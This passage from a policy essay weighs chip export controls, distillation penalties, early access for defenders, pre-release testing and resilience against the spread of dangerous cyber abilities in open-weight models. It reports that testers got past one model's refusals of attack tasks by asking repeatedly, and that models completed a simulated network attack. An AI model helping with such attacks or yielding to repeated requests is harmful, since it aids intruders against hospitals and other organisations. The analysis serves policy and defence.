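The political argument is about who controls the most capable systems. In August 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, alongside the weights of a small model, Muse Glimmer. He wrote that it was "inherently problematic" to treat an extreme concentration of power as the only safe path, according to Financial Express' *Meta launches AI model that runs on your PC*. If only three companies have the strongest models, they decide which hospitals, banks and governments get access, and their own governments can pressure them.

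Zuckerberg has a commercial interest in this, and Fortune (2026) reported that critics found the essay self-serving. Meta had also kept its larger Muse Spark model closed at first, partly for safety reasons. But Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, who called Zuckerberg "annoyingly out of touch", still agreed with him that open-source AI is important. The concern about concentrated power doesn't depend on Meta's motives. But it becomes a weaker reason for openness as models become more dangerous, because giving many people an ability also gives it to some who will misuse it.

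### Five policies under three lags

Chip controls, penalties for distillation and tests before release can all delay the spread of an ability. Staged access and general resilience are ways to use that delay. Nobody has measured how well any of these policies works at different lags, so the comparison below is a judgement based on how each one operates.

| Policy | Lag of three months | Lag of nine months | Lag of two years |
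|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Three more months would double the buffer, but new rules come too late for models already in training | Three more months add a third | Three more months add an eighth |
| Penalties for distillation | Could add the most, but rivals release new models before a penalty arrives | Could still add several months | Little to gain, since copying clearly isn't keeping followers close |
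| Staged access for defenders | Time to fix the most widely used software | Time for most users to install the fixes | Time to include small organisations, and a weaker case for excluding anyone |
| Tests before weights are released | Most valuable, and hardest to fit in | Time to set the tests using the closed model first | Mostly a check that defences against an old ability work |
| General resilience | Emergency measures only | Training, monitoring and some replacement of old systems | Large projects, such as rebuilding old networks |

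The three extra months in the first row come from the earlier formula for the lag, in which halving a follower's chips adds ln 2 / ln 15 = 0.26 years. Controls might cut the supply by more or less than half, and a follower that relies on distillation might lose less time than the formula gives.

### Chip controls

Export controls make it harder to train a frontier model, so fewer companies can match one quickly. The American government has tightened them, and Anthropic supports them. But in an interview with Wiblin, Toner said there had been "very little clarity" about the goal, partly because politicians could support anything that would hurt China without deciding what the controls were meant to achieve.

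They are a poor way to keep a fixed capability from spreading. Suppose that matching some dangerous ability takes 100,000 H100 chips today, and that the compute required falls tenfold a year, Epoch AI's best guess. The November rule lets a Chinese company rent about 760 H100s without a licence. The same training run, taking the same length of time, would fit within that limit after

log₁₀(100,000 / 760) ≈ 2.1

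years. After about four years it would need only eight chips, the number Toner imagines somebody stacking in a basement. If the requirement falls only threefold a year, the first figure rises to about four and a half years.

So the controls can delay an ability's spread but not prevent it. Toner still thinks they are much more realistic as a way to limit how many companies can build the largest clusters. That goal concerns the frontier, and it matters whether the lag is short or long. A government that wants to protect hospitals from hackers should count on the controls for a few months at most, and use that time to strengthen the hospitals' defenses.

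### Penalties for distillation

Washington has so far relied mainly on threats. An interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies can sell to listed firms. But in June 2026 the Trump administration held off on adding them to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026).

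Moonshot launched Kimi K3 the following month, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took a harder line. He said the government supported open-source AI, but that "open source is not open season on American IP". He said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for Chinese firms whose covert distillation amounted to theft (Güldoğan, 2026, *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft*).

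On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made the most detailed official accusation yet against six Chinese companies. dpa-AFX's *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms On Theft Of American AI Capabilities* (2026) lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said the companies had been distilling American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft* reports that the agencies also called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development. The public evidence does not support a claim as strong as "critical core".

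The agencies advised American developers to verify identities, look for coordinated accounts and quietly or openly move suspected distillers to weaker models. Officials admitted that this could affect legitimate users.

AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The two governments were also preparing for a meeting on 24 September between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, who were expected to discuss AI. Reuters' *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology* (2026) noted that the accusations could complicate relations before the meeting. The delay in June suggests that the administration weighs any penalty against what else it wants from Beijing.

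American developers of closed models have a safety argument for penalties as well as a commercial one. The Frontier Model Forum warns that distillation can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. This is true, but it is a weak argument in the case of open weights, because users can remove the safeguards from any open-weight model, including one trained without Claude's outputs. The main safety benefit of stopping distillation would be a longer lag.

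Zuckerberg is the best-known American defender of the practice. He wants to protect "the principle that you can learn from anything you can observe", and says the US can't lead in open models if it restricts itself. Meta had made Muse Glimmer by distilling its own larger model, Muse Spark 1.2. China's commerce ministry also says that companies everywhere use the technique, and accuses the Americans of a double standard, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

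His principle covers less than it seems to. Nobody has accused Meta of anything for distilling its own model, and the American complaints concern false accounts, broken terms of use and attempts to extract reasoning that developers deliberately hide from customers. The principle is more persuasive for the ordinary answers that customers pay for. A law that punished training on those answers would also apply to university groups and American start-ups, so the penalties would need to target fraud and the extraction of hidden reasoning.

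Government action is also slow. By the agencies' own account, their advisory came almost two years after the campaigns began. If followers are three months behind, that is enough time for several generations of models, and sanctions can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Technical defences act faster, which is one reason to expect more from Anthropic's filters than from the Treasury's sanctions.

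### Access for defenders first

A developer can give a new model first to the people who protect software, so that they can find flaws and distribute fixes while attackers are still using older models. OpenAI set out plans for such a programme in December 2025. ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* quotes the company's reasoning that defenders are "often outnumbered and under-resourced". OpenAI was also testing Aardvark, an agent that reads code, finds flaws and proposes repairs. Aardvark had already found previously unknown flaws in open-source projects, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*.

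When access to a model is restricted, somebody has to choose which defenders get it, and most of the world's organisations won't be among them. According to Singh's *Why Mark Zuckerberg thinks banning Chinese AI models won't help the US*, Zuckerberg told the Financial Times that restricted access can leave organisations relying on open-source models to fix their vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei of Anthropic replies that wider access doesn't automatically improve security.

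Both are probably right, because finding a flaw and fixing it are different jobs. A browser maker with early access can repair the browser for every user. A water company with 20-year-old control software benefits much less from a list of its weaknesses, because replacing the software takes years. Early access therefore works best for widely used products that update themselves, and even a three-month lag leaves time to repair some of them.

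The advantage of early access also depends on rivals. Anthropic's partners had only a few weeks before OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do something similar. The safeguards on the public version of GPT-5.5 may have preserved much of the partners' advantage, but a competing model with weaker safeguards would have ended it.

### Tests before release

Publishing weights is irreversible, so it makes sense to check for dangerous abilities first. Developers' own safeguards offer little protection afterwards. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's cyber tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. Kimi K3 never refused to help with attacks in the joint British and American tests.

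Amodei wrote that open models "potentially present a higher risk", but he wants every sufficiently powerful model tested, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The article also mentions a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria plan attacks using mostly closed AI, which is a practical reason not to single out open weights. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers an industry-led body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers.

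Zuckerberg objects that the leading laboratories would then be judging their open competitors, and he doubts they want an open model to succeed. A government institute would have less of a conflict of interest than an industry body. But the United States may exempt open-weight models, whose release nobody can undo, from voluntary safety testing. Reuters' *Wegen China-Konkurrenz* (a German-language report from August) cites earlier statements by insiders that Trump wants this exemption. In Europe, *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) found significant gaps in the EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models.

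Preliminary testing needn't add much to a three-month lag. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, and the two institutes published their results a week later, four days before the weights were due. But the institutes had no power over the release, which went ahead after they had found that the model could complete a network attack.

Regulators would also have to decide what counts as a failure. Moonshot says it aims not to release weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Kimi K3 would pass that test, because closed models were already better at attacking networks. But the closed models had safeguards, while K3's users could use it without restriction. When the lag is two years, a standard based on the frontier is fairly safe, since defenders have had time to deal with what the closed models could do. At three months, the same standard would allow the release of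 abilities that most organisations had only just heard of. It would be better to base the standard on whether defences are ready, though regulators would find that much harder to measure than benchmark performance.

A test can lead to more than a yes or no, since developers could release a weakened model immediately and the full one later. Moonshot says its filtering lowered K3.1 Pro's cyber score by about ten points without harming its general coding skills. The weakened model still solves most of the cyber problems, so this approach looks useful alongside other defences but too weak to replace them.

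### General resilience

Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into avoiding harmful use, defending against it and remedying the damage. In their example, a criminal uses a language model to write convincing phishing emails to a company's staff. The company can make its employees' contact details harder to find, so fewer emails arrive. It can train staff to spot the emails and limit who can open sensitive files, so fewer attacks succeed. It can also plant false documents among the real ones, so a thief who gets in learns less.

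Toner suggests larger projects: retraining the operators of critical infrastructure, planning for recovery from major cyberattacks, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. These projects also help against conventional criminals, ordinary epidemics and people who misuse closed models. They depend less on an accurate forecast of the lag than any other policy in the comparison, and would still be worthwhile if somebody stole a closed model's weights and the lag dropped to zero.

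The weakness of Toner's strategy is that developing vaccines and replacing old computer systems takes years. Under a three-month lag, most of that work has to begin before anyone has demonstrated the dangerous ability. Toner concedes that her strategy could fail if AI advances very fast and several new threats arrive together, but she thinks trying to block access indefinitely would fail too, and would restrict freedom considerably. Hospitals and town councils also have to pay for these defenses even though they had no part in creating the danger, so governments will probably have to cover some of the cost.

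Zero Energy raises a more specific doubt, because two models got through a network that already had many of the protections experts recommend, including separate domains for corporate, management and research systems, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection on each machine. But AISI had switched off some of Windows' security features for technical reasons, a set-up mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended, and no security team was watching. Haigh said the result doesn't show that a model could evade a capable security team. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack lasted more than 15 hours, which would give such a team some time to notice it and cut the network off. Haigh now wants organisations to deal with newly found vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, which few can do without automated tools of their own.
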